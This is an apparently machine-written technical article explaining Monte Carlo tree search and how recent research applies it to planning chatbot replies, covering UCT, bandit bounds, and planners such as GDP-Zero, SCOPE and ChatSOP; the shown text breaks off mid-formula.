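# Monte Carlo tree search for planning and safety-testing conversations with language models

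## What Monte Carlo tree search is, and why conversation calls for looking ahead

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method for choosing the next step in a multi-step process. It simulates many possible futures from the present position, records how each turns out, and uses the results to decide which steps to simulate next. "Monte Carlo" refers to estimating a quantity by random sampling. The "tree" is the record of the futures tried, which branches wherever a different step could follow. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) classes MCTS as a best-first search, meaning that the tree grows fastest where earlier simulations looked promising, though some simulations still go to branches that have been explored less. The method and much of its vocabulary come from programs that play the board game Go.

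Since at least 2020, researchers have also used Monte Carlo tree search to plan conversations, where it chooses a chatbot's next reply. The chatbot usually runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write plausible continuations. Without planning, the model writes a reply that suits the conversation so far. A planner has the model propose several replies, simulates how the conversation might continue after each, and sends the one whose continuations went best.

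### A conversation as a series of decisions

To search over conversations, a program needs a formal description of one, usually a Markov decision process, which is a standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) define the state, s, as the conversation so far, ending with a message from the user. The move, a, is one chatbot reply from a short list of candidates. The next state, s′, is the conversation with that reply and the user's answer added. Because the user's answer is uncertain, the model includes a transition function, T(s, a, s′), which is the probability that move a in state s leads to state s′. A reward, R(s, a, s′), scores the exchange with a number.

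The planner's designer chooses what the reward measures and what counts as a move. Chen and colleagues tried two rewards: the length of the user's messages, as a rough measure of engagement, and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for detecting harmful content. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) use dialogue acts as moves. These are types of utterance, such as an emotional appeal or a request for a donation, and the language model supplies the wording. Their reward is the likelihood that the conversation reaches its goal.

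"Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and the move. Even the whole transcript is an incomplete state, because it leaves out much of what drives a real person's next message, such as what she wants and hasn't mentioned. A planner has to estimate that part.

The planner tries to make the expected cumulative reward as large as possible:

E[ r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r(H) ]

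Here r(1) is the reward for the coming exchange, r(2) the reward for the one after it, and so on up to the horizon H, the number of exchanges the planner takes into account. Chen and colleagues ran their test conversations for five exchanges. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces later rewards more than earlier ones. With γ at 0.9, for example, the reward for the third exchange is multiplied by 0.81. Two reasons to discount are that forecasts get less accurate further ahead and that the user may leave. The E stands for "expected value", the average over all the answers the user might give, with each weighted by its probability.

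The same quantity has a recursive form, which is closer to what a search computes:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The sum runs over every state s′ that could follow. Q(s, a) is the value of making move a in state s, and V(s′) is the value of the best move available in s′. The value of a reply is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the user's possible answers.

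Nobody can compute this sum in full for a real conversation. With five candidate replies at each state and only three possible user answers to each, five exchanges give 15⁵, or 759,375, different conversations, and real users have far more than three things they might say. Chen and colleagues rule out the textbook methods for solving Markov decision processes for this reason. MCTS avoids the full calculation by sampling. As Baier points out in *Research Summary*, it doesn't need explicit transition probabilities, only a generative model that can produce a plausible next state on demand. For a conversation, that means a user simulator, a model that plays the human speaker.

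### What greedy selection misses

Suppose a user tells a health chatbot that he keeps putting off a visit to the dentist, and the chatbot has two candidate replies. Reply A urges him to book the appointment today. Reply B asks what it is about the visit that puts him off. A judge, meaning a model that scores replies, gives A 0.6, because it is direct and useful, and gives B 0.4, because a question has not solved anything yet. After A the user promises to get round to it and the conversation peters out, which earns 0.2. After B he admits that he is afraid of the injection, the chatbot can deal with that, and the later part of the conversation earns 0.9. (The numbers are invented.)

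Greedy selection takes the move with the best immediate score, so it sends A and scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 in total. Lookahead compares the totals and sends B, which scores 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3.

Greedy selection is the formula above with γ set to 0. In this example, B wins whenever γ is above 2/7, or about 0.29; with a lower γ, the planner would pick A even after a perfect search. Lookahead is a better criterion than greedy selection, but it depends on a prediction of how the user will respond, which is more worrying than its sensitivity to γ. Suppose B earns the later 0.9 only if the user opens up, and nothing further if he does not. B is then worth 0.4 + 0.9p, where p is the probability that he opens up, and it beats A only if p is above 4/9. If the user simulator makes people more forthcoming than they are, the planner will pick B in cases where A was right.

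There are three reasons to expect many cases like this in conversation. First, the outcome that matters often shows only at the end. A persuader learns at the close whether the other person will donate, and Chen and colleagues make the same point about engagement and safety, which build up over the whole exchange. Second, the chatbot's replies affect what the user says next. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two answers that Llama Guard 2 would rate as equally harmless, one of which mentions vapes and so makes the user more likely to bring up drugs. Third, the chatbot can't take back a message. It can apologise or rephrase, but the user has already read the original, which stays in the transcript.

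This last feature distinguishes dialogue from some other uses of search with language models. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applies MCTS to puzzles and mathematics problems, where the program can explore bad lines of reasoning until its search budget runs out and then return the best complete line it found. A dialogue planner can also discard simulated conversations, but in the real one it has to commit to a single reply and then wait for an answer that may match none of its simulations.

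Training is an alternative to search. If a judge's score already reflected everything that would follow from a reply, picking the reply with the top score would be the best policy, and one can train a language model towards that ideal. Chen and colleagues accept that such training can produce farsighted replies, but they object that it requires human preference labels and that a chatbot's owner has to repeat it for every new use with a different reward. Search leaves the language model unchanged and does the computation when a reply is needed.

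Their experiments partly support looking ahead. They compared several ways of choosing replies on 100 conversation openings, over five exchanges each. A planner that looked ahead using a small, fast model of how conversations develop earned more of both rewards than greedy selection, and deeper search helped up to about four exchanges, after which the gain levelled off. Ordinary MCTS, with a full language model playing the user in every simulation, tended to do worse than greedy selection when it had only seconds to search. A few simulations give a noisy estimate of the future, which can be a poorer guide than a decent score of the immediate result. A language model also played the user in these tests, so the results concern simulated people.

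### The four steps of a simulation

Each pass of the search is called a simulation and has four steps. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks, calls them selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation. In the dentist conversation, suppose γ is 1 and the first two simulations have tried each reply once, with totals of 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. The tree now contains the user's opening message, the two replies, and one simulated answer to each.

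The third simulation begins with selection, in which the planner moves down the tree from the opening message. At each state, it picks the move with the best value after adding a bonus that is larger for moves the search has tried less often. A and B have one visit each, so the planner picks B for its higher value and reaches the stored answer in which the user says he hates injections. Selection stops there because the search hasn't tried any moves from that state.

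The next step is expansion. The language model proposes replies to the remark about injections. B1 explains how dentists numb the gum beforehand, and B2 says that many people feel the same way. The planner picks a reply it has not tried, in this case B2. The user simulator then writes an answer ("I suppose so"), and the planner adds the new state to the tree.

In the evaluation step, the planner estimates how good the new state is. The classic method is a rollout, in which the simulated conversation continues, with replies chosen quickly or at random, until it ends or reaches a depth limit. The planner then adds up the rewards. Suppose the rewards after the first exchange add up to 0.5 in this simulation. Adding the 0.4 from B gives a total of 0.9.

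Backpropagation carries the result back up the path. Each move on the path has a visit count N and a value Q, and both change. The count goes up by one, and the value shifts towards the new result:

new Q = old Q + (G − old Q) / N

G is what the simulation earned from that move onwards, and N is the count after the increase. For B this gives 1.3 + (0.9 − 1.3)/2 = 1.1. B2, which had no history, gets a count of 1 and a value of 0.5, since the 0.4 came before it. The rule does no more than keep a running average. A few further simulations might go like this:

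| Simulation | Path | Total | A: visits, value | B: visits, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 1, 0.80 | 0, none |
| 2 | B | 1.3 | 1, 0.80 | 1, 1.30 |
| 3 | B, then B2 | 0.9 | 1, 0.80 | 2, 1.10 |
| 4 | A | 0.9 | 2, 0.85 | 2, 1.10 |
| 5 | B, then B1 | 1.4 | 2, 0.85 | 3, 1.20 |

In the fourth simulation, the search returns to A even though B has the higher value, because one visit is little evidence and the allowance for rarely tried moves has grown. When the budget runs out, the planner sends a reply. Chen and colleagues' planner chooses the reply with the highest value, while Yu and colleagues' planner chooses the dialogue act with the most visits. The real user then answers, and the search starts again from the real state.

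B's average in the table understates what B is worth because it includes the weak follow-up B2, which a sensible chatbot would never choose. Coulom measured this bias in Go on a small 9×9 board in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. After 128 simulations, the average was about 3 points below his reference value. Using only the value of the best follow-up was much worse, overshooting by 37 points, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The maximum became as accurate as the average only after many thousands of simulations. Yu and colleagues ran between 5 and 50 simulations per reply, and with so few, a planner is probably better off using the average.

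### From Go to dialogue

The method took shape in Coulom's 2006 paper. Chess programs searched a tree of moves and applied a hand-written formula to the positions at its tips, but no one had found a good formula for Go. Some programs instead finished the game many times with random moves and averaged the results. Coulom used those random games to build the tree, one game at a time, with later games favouring moves that had done well. He never ruled out a move permanently, because a move may look bad until the search reaches a strong follow-up. (Reply B in the dentist example is a move of this kind.) His program, Crazy Stone, won a computer Go tournament, which he attributed largely to luck. In longer matches it won 61% of its games against Indigo, a rival Monte Carlo program. Against the conventional program GNU Go, it won 25% with four minutes a game and 36% with sixteen, so it was still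 the weaker player but improved with more time.

In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT, an algorithm with a rule for selecting which moves to simulate, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. UCT treats the moves available at each state as slot machines with unknown payouts, and divides its plays between the machine that has paid best so far and those it has hardly tried. They proved that for a decision process of finite length, the probability of choosing the wrong first move approaches zero as the number of simulations grows. Selective search saves a larger share of the work as the search gets deeper. A planner that can ignore half the moves at every level does (1/2)ᴰ of the work over D levels, or 1/32 for five levels.

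AlphaGo made the method famous ten years later. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimated that a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. They trained one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to predict the winner from a position. MCTS combined the two, evaluating positions by giving equal weight to the predicted winner and the result of a fast rollout. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

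A dialogue planner differs from AlphaGo in several ways. The rules of Go determine every legal move, but a conversation allows any sentence, so a model has to propose a short list of replies, and the search can only choose among those. The variety of possible wordings also makes the search itself less effective. Kocsis and Szepesvári warn that their method loses its advantage over plain random sampling if the search seldom returns to a state it has seen before, and two simulated users will hardly ever phrase an answer identically.

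Go also has a clear winner, so AlphaGo's reward could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every point before the end. People can disagree about whether a chatbot comforted someone or persuaded her fairly, so the planner's builder has to choose a substitute measure, and the planner will optimize for that measure.

Conversation is also harder to simulate than Go. A Go program can compute exactly what the board will look like after a move. A dialogue planner has to sample the user's answer, and, as Yu and colleagues stress, nobody knows the true distribution of those answers. One slightly improbable answer stored high in the tree distorts everything simulated below it. UCT guarantees only that, with enough simulations, the search will find the best reply to the simulated user, which may not be the best reply to a real one.

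The user may not be an opponent, whereas a Go program has to plan for the other side's strongest move. Suppose that after some reply, four users in five would answer in a way that leads to a reward of 0.9, and the fifth in a way that leads to 0.1. The reply is worth 0.1 if the user is assumed to be an opponent, but 0.74, the average, if the user is an ordinary person. A planner that always assumed an opponent would be needlessly cautious with most people, though the assumption is appropriate when the user is a tester trying to provoke bad behaviour.

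Conversation is less like Go than like the other problem on which Kocsis and Szepesvári tried their algorithm, in which a sailing boat has to cross a grid by the shortest route while the wind keeps changing. The sailor does not control the wind, but it changes by chance rather than to oppose him. The mathematics of UCT covers this kind of chance as readily as it covers games. However, the sailor has a reliable model of the wind, while a dialogue planner has no equally reliable model of how the other person will reply.

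The first dialogue planners of this kind used trained models. In *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning and Learning for Goal-Oriented Dialogues*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2020) studied negotiation, where the hidden part of the state is what the other side wants. They used MCTS to produce better dialogues than their agent could manage unaided, trained the agent on those dialogues, and repeated the cycle. They report that the agent clearly outperformed the best earlier systems and that its language stayed human-like, which is a known difficulty for agents that learn from their own output. In *Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Monte Carlo Tree Search with Dueling Network*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) combined the search with a trained network that estimates the value of moves in task-completion dialogues. Yang and colleagues (2021) built another tree-search planner. According to Yu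 and colleagues, both Wang's group and Yang's assumed that a given move always leads to the same next state, which removes the user's unpredictability from the model.

Yu and colleagues also explain why this line of work ran into difficulty. Trained simulators and value estimates are only as good as the annotated dialogues they are learned from, and an unrealistic reply early in a simulation degrades the turns after it. For persuasion, the annotations are doubtful because people persuade in different ways and nobody can say which is right. When Yu and colleagues trained models to predict a human persuader's next dialogue act, their best accuracy was between 18% and 25%.

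In 2023 two groups used large language models to avoid the training. Hao and colleagues had a single model both propose the steps of a solution and, under a different prompt, predict the situation that each step would lead to. This solved 64% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, while having the model reason straight through to an answer solved almost none. Yu and colleagues did the same for conversation in a planner named GDP-Zero. Using prompts alone, they had ChatGPT suggest the dialogue acts, write the chatbot's lines, play the other person and estimate whether that person would donate.

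## Choosing the moves so that the tree stays small enough to search

A language model writes by picking tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. Four such replies in a row have more possible forms than a game of Go has move sequences. Nearly all of these replies are gibberish, but even if only five tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 5²⁰ sensible replies, or about 95 trillion.

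A planner therefore needs a much shorter list of moves. The length of that list, called the branching factor, largely determines how far ahead the planner can search. With seven moves per state, there are 7⁵, or 16,807, possible sequences over five turns. With five moves there are only 3,125, but if the user can answer each move in three ways, the total rises to the 759,375 conversations counted earlier.

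A planner with time for 50 simulations can explore only a small part of any of these trees. If each simulation adds one state and the search fills the tree level by level, 50 states don't quite fill two levels with seven moves per state (7 + 49 = 56). With three moves they fill three levels (39 states), and with two moves they fill four (30 states). MCTS goes deeper than this along promising paths, but each extra move on the list still leaves fewer simulations for searching deeper.

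### Dialogue acts, and how GDP-Zero works

Yu and colleagues' planner, GDP-Zero, uses dialogue acts as its moves. They tested it on PersuasionForGood, a collection of 300 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. It has labels for 17 acts, of which they kept seven. Four are persuasive strategies: a logical appeal, an emotional appeal, an appeal to the charity's record, and a question about what the other person knows or thinks about the charity. The other three are a greeting, a request for a donation, and "other", which covers any reply without a persuasive strategy.

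GDP-Zero needs no training because it prompts one language model to do all four jobs mentioned earlier. The model serves as the prior, which suggests acts, and the speaker, which turns a plain description of the chosen act into the chatbot's line. It also serves as the user simulator and the value function, which replaces the rollout with an estimate of the chance of a donation.

To move GDP-Zero to a new task, a developer writes a new list of acts and new prompts. This is convenient, but a mistaken idea of what persuades people can affect all four jobs at once, and GDP-Zero has no independent component to catch it.

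Dialogue acts keep the tree small by ignoring wording, so a clumsy emotional appeal and a good one count as the same move. The model also sometimes writes a line that doesn't match its assigned act. GDP-Zero recovers some of the lost detail at the end of the search. It stores several lines for each act and, after choosing an act, sends the stored line whose simulated continuations went best. Yu and colleagues tested this step by removing it. With Codex, an older OpenAI model, the planner's lines then beat the human persuaders' original lines in 41% of comparisons, down from 45%. With ChatGPT, the rate stayed near 91%. ChatGPT also judged the comparisons, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that choosing among wordings matters more when the model writes unevenly.

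Planning with acts produces a plan that people can read. In conversations with real people, ChatGPT without search relied heavily on logical appeals in turns 3 to 5, while GDP-Zero divided its choices fairly evenly between appeals to logic, emotion and the charity's record. GDP-Zero also asked for a donation less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often in the next five. A developer can check a pattern like this against common sense much more easily than a list of sentences.

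Dialogue acts suit tasks with a few recognisable strategies, such as persuasion or emotional support. They suit hotel or restaurant booking less well, because each act there combines a subject, an intention and several details, as in recommending a hotel by name and price. Yu and colleagues expect the number of combinations to make their method very inefficient, and suggest using separate trees for the broad decision and the details. Even for persuasion, they say the model's speed and limits on access to it restricted them to seven acts. In the live test they ran 10 simulations per reply, an average of about 1.4 per act.

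### Why the prior needs smoothing

The prior tells the search which acts to try first. To obtain one, Yu and colleagues ask the model 15 times which act should come next, with the randomness of its output turned up enough for the answers to vary. They then count the answers and add one to every count, a correction known as add-one smoothing. With seven acts, the prior for act a is

P(a) = (n(a) + 1) / (15 + 7)

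where n(a) is the number of times the model named that act. Here is an invented set of answers:

| Act | Times named | Share of answers | Smoothed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 9 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Emotional appeal | 4 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Appeal to the charity's record | 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Each of the other four acts | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The last row is the reason for smoothing. GDP-Zero selects moves with a rule called PUCT, which in its standard form multiplies the bonus for rarely tried moves by the prior. If the prior is zero, so is the bonus, however long the search has neglected the move. A small positive prior lets the bonus grow until the search tries the act at least once, provided there are enough simulations. (The formula that Yu and colleagues print leaves the prior out, although their algorithm computes and stores it. If their program followed the printed formula, smoothing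 would have no effect on the search.)

Fifteen answers are too few to rule out an act just because it never appears. An act that the model names 5% of the time has a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of being absent from all 15. However, smoothing makes the prior flatter than the model's answers. The four unnamed acts in the table together receive 18% of the prior, and an act named all 15 times would get only 73%.

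### Whole replies, and candidates that are nearly the same

Chen and colleagues use complete replies as moves. At each turn their planner, SCOPE, has a language model write five candidates, and the search chooses which one to send. This method needs no predefined list of acts, and the search evaluates the actual sentence that the user will read. Whole replies therefore suit open-ended conversation, particularly when a single word can change the direction of the conversation, as the mention of vapes did in the earlier example. The drawback is narrower coverage, since all five candidates may express the same idea.

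To make the candidates differ, Chen and colleagues generate them by diverse beam search, which builds several replies in parallel and penalises a reply for repeating words from another. This varies the wording, but the replies can still mean much the same thing. When a user asked for the chatbot's favourite Hollywood actor and actress, four of the five candidates named Tom Hanks and four named Emma Stone. One said that Hanks and Stone were its favourites, and another said that it was a big fan of both.

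Near-duplicate candidates waste simulations. If three of five candidates are paraphrases of one another and the search divides 20 simulations evenly, 12 of them go to what is effectively one reply. The waste compounds with depth. Five candidates per state give 3,125 sequences over five turns, but if three of the five always mean the same thing, only 3⁵, or 243, of those sequences differ in meaning.

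Duplicates can also bias the choice. When a planner sends the candidate with the highest estimated value, a reply that appears three times has three chances to be overestimated. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the three will exceed the reply's true value by about 0.08 on average. A prior based on counts has the opposite effect and disfavors duplicated replies, because it splits one reply's probability among its paraphrases and gives each a smaller bonus.

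The simplest way to detect near-duplicate replies is to compare their texts, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, but this catches only near-identical wording. A better method converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the cosine similarity between each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Five candidates have only ten pairs, so this takes little compute. The developer still has to choose a threshold, preferably by labelling some pairs by hand, and embeddings can miss a small but decisive difference such as the word "not". For a planner, two replies are duplicates if the conversation would continue the same way after either one. The most relevant test is therefore to simulate a few user answers to each reply and see whether the answers differ, though this uses some of the time that removing duplicates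 was meant to save. The planner can then drop one reply from each duplicate pair and ask the model for one that takes a different approach.

The one use of duplicates is to show how noisy the scoring is. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks whether the chatbot believes in love at first sight, and two of the five candidates say that the idea is romantic but that getting to know someone matters. SCOPE gave them values of −0.13 and −0.12. A greedy method that simulated one exchange ahead scored them −1.14 and 2.7. That gap is almost two thirds of the range of the greedy scores for all five candidates. The wording may account for some of it, but a difference this large between two paraphrases is a reason to distrust the greedy scores.

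### Choosing a model, or choosing when to stop asking

A planner can also make a narrower decision and leave the content of the reply to something else. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses search to decide which of several language models should answer each turn. Conversations last up to eight turns, so three models give 3⁸, or 6,561, possible full-length sequences, and six models give about 1.7 million. The models run with randomness turned off, so choosing a given model in a given state nearly always produces the same text.

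Zhang and colleagues scored each conversation by the share of a checklist of user requirements that it met. On general conversations, a search over three Qwen models met 94.1% of the requirements, and a search over three Llama models met 91.9%. Searching over all six met 95.0%, so the longer list added less than one point to the result of the better set of three. Looking ahead helped more, since choosing greedily among the same six models met 90.1%. The simulated user and the judge that guided the search also produced these scores, so Zhang and colleagues treat the search results as an approximate upper limit.

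Routing of this kind suits an operator who already runs several models with different strengths. However, it does not let the planner specify the kind of reply or avoid a mistake that every model would make.

A planner faces a different narrow decision when the user wants one item from a known list, such as a film or a piece of furniture. In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) give their planner, CUP, two kinds of move. It can ask about an attribute and offer a set of possible answers, or it can commit to an item. A language model proposes the specific questions. CUP keeps a probability for each item on the list, together called its belief, and updates this belief after every answer.

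CUP uses its belief about which item the user wants to set the prior for each move. It measures the uncertainty in that belief as entropy, −Σ b(c) log b(c), where b(c) is the probability that the user wants item c. Entropy is zero when one item has probability 1 and highest when every item is equally likely. A move's expected information gain is the expected reduction in entropy, averaged over the user's possible answers. CUP sets each move's prior in proportion to e raised to its expected gain.

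If there are 300 equally likely items, a question that divides them into three equal groups has an expected gain of ln 3, or 1.10, because 100 items remain whatever the answer. Guessing one item at random has an expected gain of only 0.02, since the user will almost certainly reject it and leave 299. If these are the only two moves, the question gets a prior of 0.75 and the guess gets 0.25. The exponential ensures that no proposed move gets a prior of zero, as adding one does in GDP-Zero.

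CUP's items don't have that protection, because when an answer contradicts an item, CUP sets the item's probability to zero for the rest of the conversation. One misunderstood answer can therefore remove the thing the user wants. CUP also assumes that the user's goal is on the list. In the tests it always was, because Ling and colleagues built each list from the correct item and 299 similar ones. Limiting the moves to asking or committing suits shopping, recommendation and perhaps fault diagnosis, but not comforting someone, where there is no hidden item to find.

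### Moves from a written procedure

Many conversations at work must follow a set order. For example, a bank's agent must verify a caller's identity before discussing the caller's card, even if another order would be more persuasive. *ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules to limit the search. It represents a standard operating procedure as a graph whose nodes are the agent's actions and the user's situations, and whose links show which nodes may follow each other. A language model drafts the graph before the conversation starts. During the conversation, MCTS considers the actions allowed within the next two levels of the graph, along with actions that the language model suggests. The search generates three actions per state, goes up to eight levels ahead, and runs three rollouts.

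For training and testing, they built a set of 3,114 Chinese conversations covering 53 tasks, such as activating a bank card or booking a hospital appointment. GPT-4o wrote the procedures and conversations, and people corrected them. The test tasks did not appear in the training data. The main measure is the percentage of turns at which the planner chose the same action as the reference conversation:

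| Model | Step-by-step prompting | Prompting with the procedure | Search with the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.6 | 63.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 82.1 | 86.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 68.6 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.4 | 52.2 | 78.4 |

The headline improvement of 27.95% for GPT-3.5 is a difference in percentage points, measured against a model that was not given the procedure. Giving GPT-3.5 the procedure accounts for 14.7 of those points, and adding search accounts for 13.3. Search adds only 4.3 points for the stronger GPT-4o. Llama 3 70B did worse when it was given the procedure without search, but adding search more than made up the loss.

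These gains are probably real, but the table doesn't show how much restricting the moves contributes, because it has no column for search without the procedure. Li and colleagues do report that the procedure helped a different search method, tree of thoughts. Agreement with a reference conversation is also a narrow test, since another action might have served the customer equally well. With search, GPT-4o matched the reference at every turn in 46.3% of conversations. For Qwen1.5-72B, search slightly lowered this figure, from 30.7% to 29.3%. In a separate comparison using Llama 3 70B, 41% of conversations reached their goal without procedural or factual errors with search, compared with 22% without it, at about eight times the cost per turn.

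The reward is supposed to combine a judge's opinion of whether the action is logical with a score for completing the task. But in the printed formula, the weight that Li and colleagues report using multiplies the completion score by zero. If the program matches the formula, the search rewarded logical sequences of actions but gave no direct reward for completing the task.

A procedure suits regulated or routine work, where some actions are wrong even if they turn out well. How much it helps depends on the quality of the graph. Li and colleagues tried six sets of procedures of varying accuracy. The inaccurate ones made little difference to the planner's results, which improved only as accuracy rose.

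### Moves that are missing from the list

The most serious failure in all these designs is that the search can't find a move that was never proposed. Kocsis and Szepesvári's guarantee that enough simulations will lead to the best move applies only to moves in the tree. More simulations make the choice among those moves more reliable, but the estimated values don't show whether a better move was left out.

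In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent invites a bank customer to a golf event, and the customer says he'll think about it. The procedure has no step for persuading him. The model that had the procedure but no search chose to answer questions, while the planner, which could also consider actions outside the procedure, tried again to persuade him. This counted as a success because the reference conversation did the same, though the customer might not see it as one. If the planner had been limited to the written steps, it could not have found that action, however far ahead it searched.

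GDP-Zero's seven acts also omit some persuasive strategies. Giving information about how to donate was the second most common strategy in the original conversations, with 362 uses, ahead of logical appeals with 325. It isn't on the list, so GDP-Zero can only give such information while performing another act. Other omissions were deliberate. For instance, Yu and colleagues removed personal stories because a chatbot has none.

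Sampling replies from a language model can also leave out useful moves. If the model would produce a useful kind of reply 10% of the time, five independent samples will miss it 59% of the time. Twenty samples reduce that to 12% but make the tree much wider. Adding an expert-written reply to the list at some test states can reveal this problem. If the search often prefers the expert's reply, the sampled replies are not good enough, and more simulations won't help.

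Progressive widening is a way to consider many moves without paying for all of them at once. The search starts with a short list at each state and adds moves as it visits that state more often. Coulom described the technique for Go in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007), where his program added moves in order of a strength that it had learned from game records. Couëtoux, Hoock and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees*, adapted it to problems with infinitely many moves. Ordinary UCT fails on those problems because it tries every move once before it repeats any, so it never gets past the first level. A common form of the rule is

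k = C × N^α, rounded up

Here k is the number of moves allowed at a state, N is the number of visits to that state, and C and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. If C is 1 and α is 0.5, k is the square root of N, rounded up. The search considers one move on the first visit, four after 10 visits, eight after 50 and ten after 100. With 50 visits, the eight moves get about six simulations each on average, whereas a fixed list of 20 would get two and a half. A state deeper in the tree with only four visits has just two moves, so its few simulations aren't divided among many moves.

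The order in which moves are added matters a great deal. In this example, the tenth move is added at visit 82, so it can get at most 19 of the 100 simulations. A dialogue planner could add acts in order of their prior, or have the language model write another reply whenever the rule allows one. Each new reply requires a call to the model, and the model will repeat itself more often as it keeps sampling, so widening would need a check for duplicates. Widening also can't find a move that the model would never write.

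None of the five planners described here is reported to use progressive widening, though other dialogue systems may well use it. GDP-Zero would gain little from it, since it has only seven acts and smoothing already puts the unlikely ones last. Progressive widening suits SCOPE better, because a language model can always write more replies after the first five.

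## Dividing the simulations between promising moves and untried ones

A planner must decide how many simulations to run for each move on its list. If it always simulates the move that looks best so far, it can abandon a good move for the rest of the search after one unlucky result. Dividing the simulations evenly avoids this, but uses most of them on moves that already look poor from earlier results.

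### The gambler's problem and UCB1

Statisticians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of plays on several slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. Suppose machine X pays $1 on 40% of plays, machine Y pays $1 on 60%, and both otherwise pay nothing. If the gambler tries each machine once, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that X pays and Y doesn't. Y's average is then 0 and X's will always be above 0, so a gambler who always plays the machine with the best average never plays Y again.

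A better rule ranks each machine by how good it could plausibly be, given how little the gambler knows about it. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published the best-known such rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), in 2002. It is based on Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, if payouts are between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n plays falls short of the true mean by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²).

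Suppose the gambler wants this chance to be no more than 1/T⁴, where T is the number of plays so far on all the machines together. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to 1/T⁴ and solving for ε gives √(2 ln T / n). UCB1 adds this margin to each machine's average payout, Q, and plays the machine with the highest total:

Q + √(2 ln T / n)

After 100 plays, the margin is 0.43 for a machine with 50 plays and 1.36 for a machine with five. Each play of a machine shrinks its margin and slightly raises the margins of the others, because ln T grows. A neglected machine therefore always gets another turn, but at longer and longer intervals.

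Unlike a gambler, a planner keeps none of the simulated rewards, so only its final choice matters. Rules designed purely to improve that choice explore more than UCB1 does. UCB1 still makes sense inside a tree, because simulations of bad follow-ups lower a move's average, as those of B2 did for reply B in the dentist example.

### UCT applies the rule at every state

Kocsis and Szepesvári's UCT uses this kind of rule to choose among the moves at each state. Chen and colleagues write it for a conversation as

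UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + λ √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) and N(s, a) are the move's value and visit count, and N(s) is the number of simulations that have visited the state. The exploration constant, λ, sets the size of the bonus. The formula is UCB1 when λ is √2, and if λ is 0, the search picks the move with the best average value. At each state on the way down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest sum of value and bonus.

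If a move has no visits, the formula divides by zero. Programs treat the bonus as infinite, so UCT tries every move once before it repeats any. With GDP-Zero's seven dialogue acts, trying each once would use seven of ten simulations on the first turn alone.

Adding 1 to the visit count softens this. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) does so in a UCB formula that chooses which of several language models should propose the next step of a plan. An unused model then gets a large but finite bonus. After ten calls, with the constant at 1, that bonus is 1.52. A model that has answered all ten calls with an average score of 0.9 has a total of 1.36, so the unused model is chosen next.

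Unlike a slot machine's average payout, a reply's average reward changes during the search. As the search finds better follow-ups to a reply, later simulations through that reply score higher than the early ones. This makes it harder to prove anything about UCT than about UCB1.

### A guarantee for long searches

Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem applies to decision processes with a fixed maximum length D and rewards between 0 and 1. The number of states and moves must also be finite, as in the general setting that Mackie, Schafer and Yazdani (2018) give for the method in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The simulator has to draw next states with their true probabilities. Because rewards over D steps can add up to D, the bonus must also be larger than in UCB1, so Kocsis and Szepesvári multiply UCB1's bonus by D.

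Under these conditions, the error in the estimated value of the starting state shrinks in proportion to (ln n)/n, where n is the number of simulations, and the chance of choosing a wrong first move falls towards zero as a power of 1/n. Shah, Xie and Xu argued in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) that the proof is incomplete because it assumes that averages inside the tree converge faster than they probably do. They proved a similar result for a version whose bonus grows as a power of the visit count rather than as its logarithm.

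Neither result helps much with a planner that runs ten simulations. UCB1 has an exact bound for the simpler case of a single row of machines, and it shows the difficulty. If a machine's true average is Δ below the best one's, the expected number of plays it gets is at most

8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

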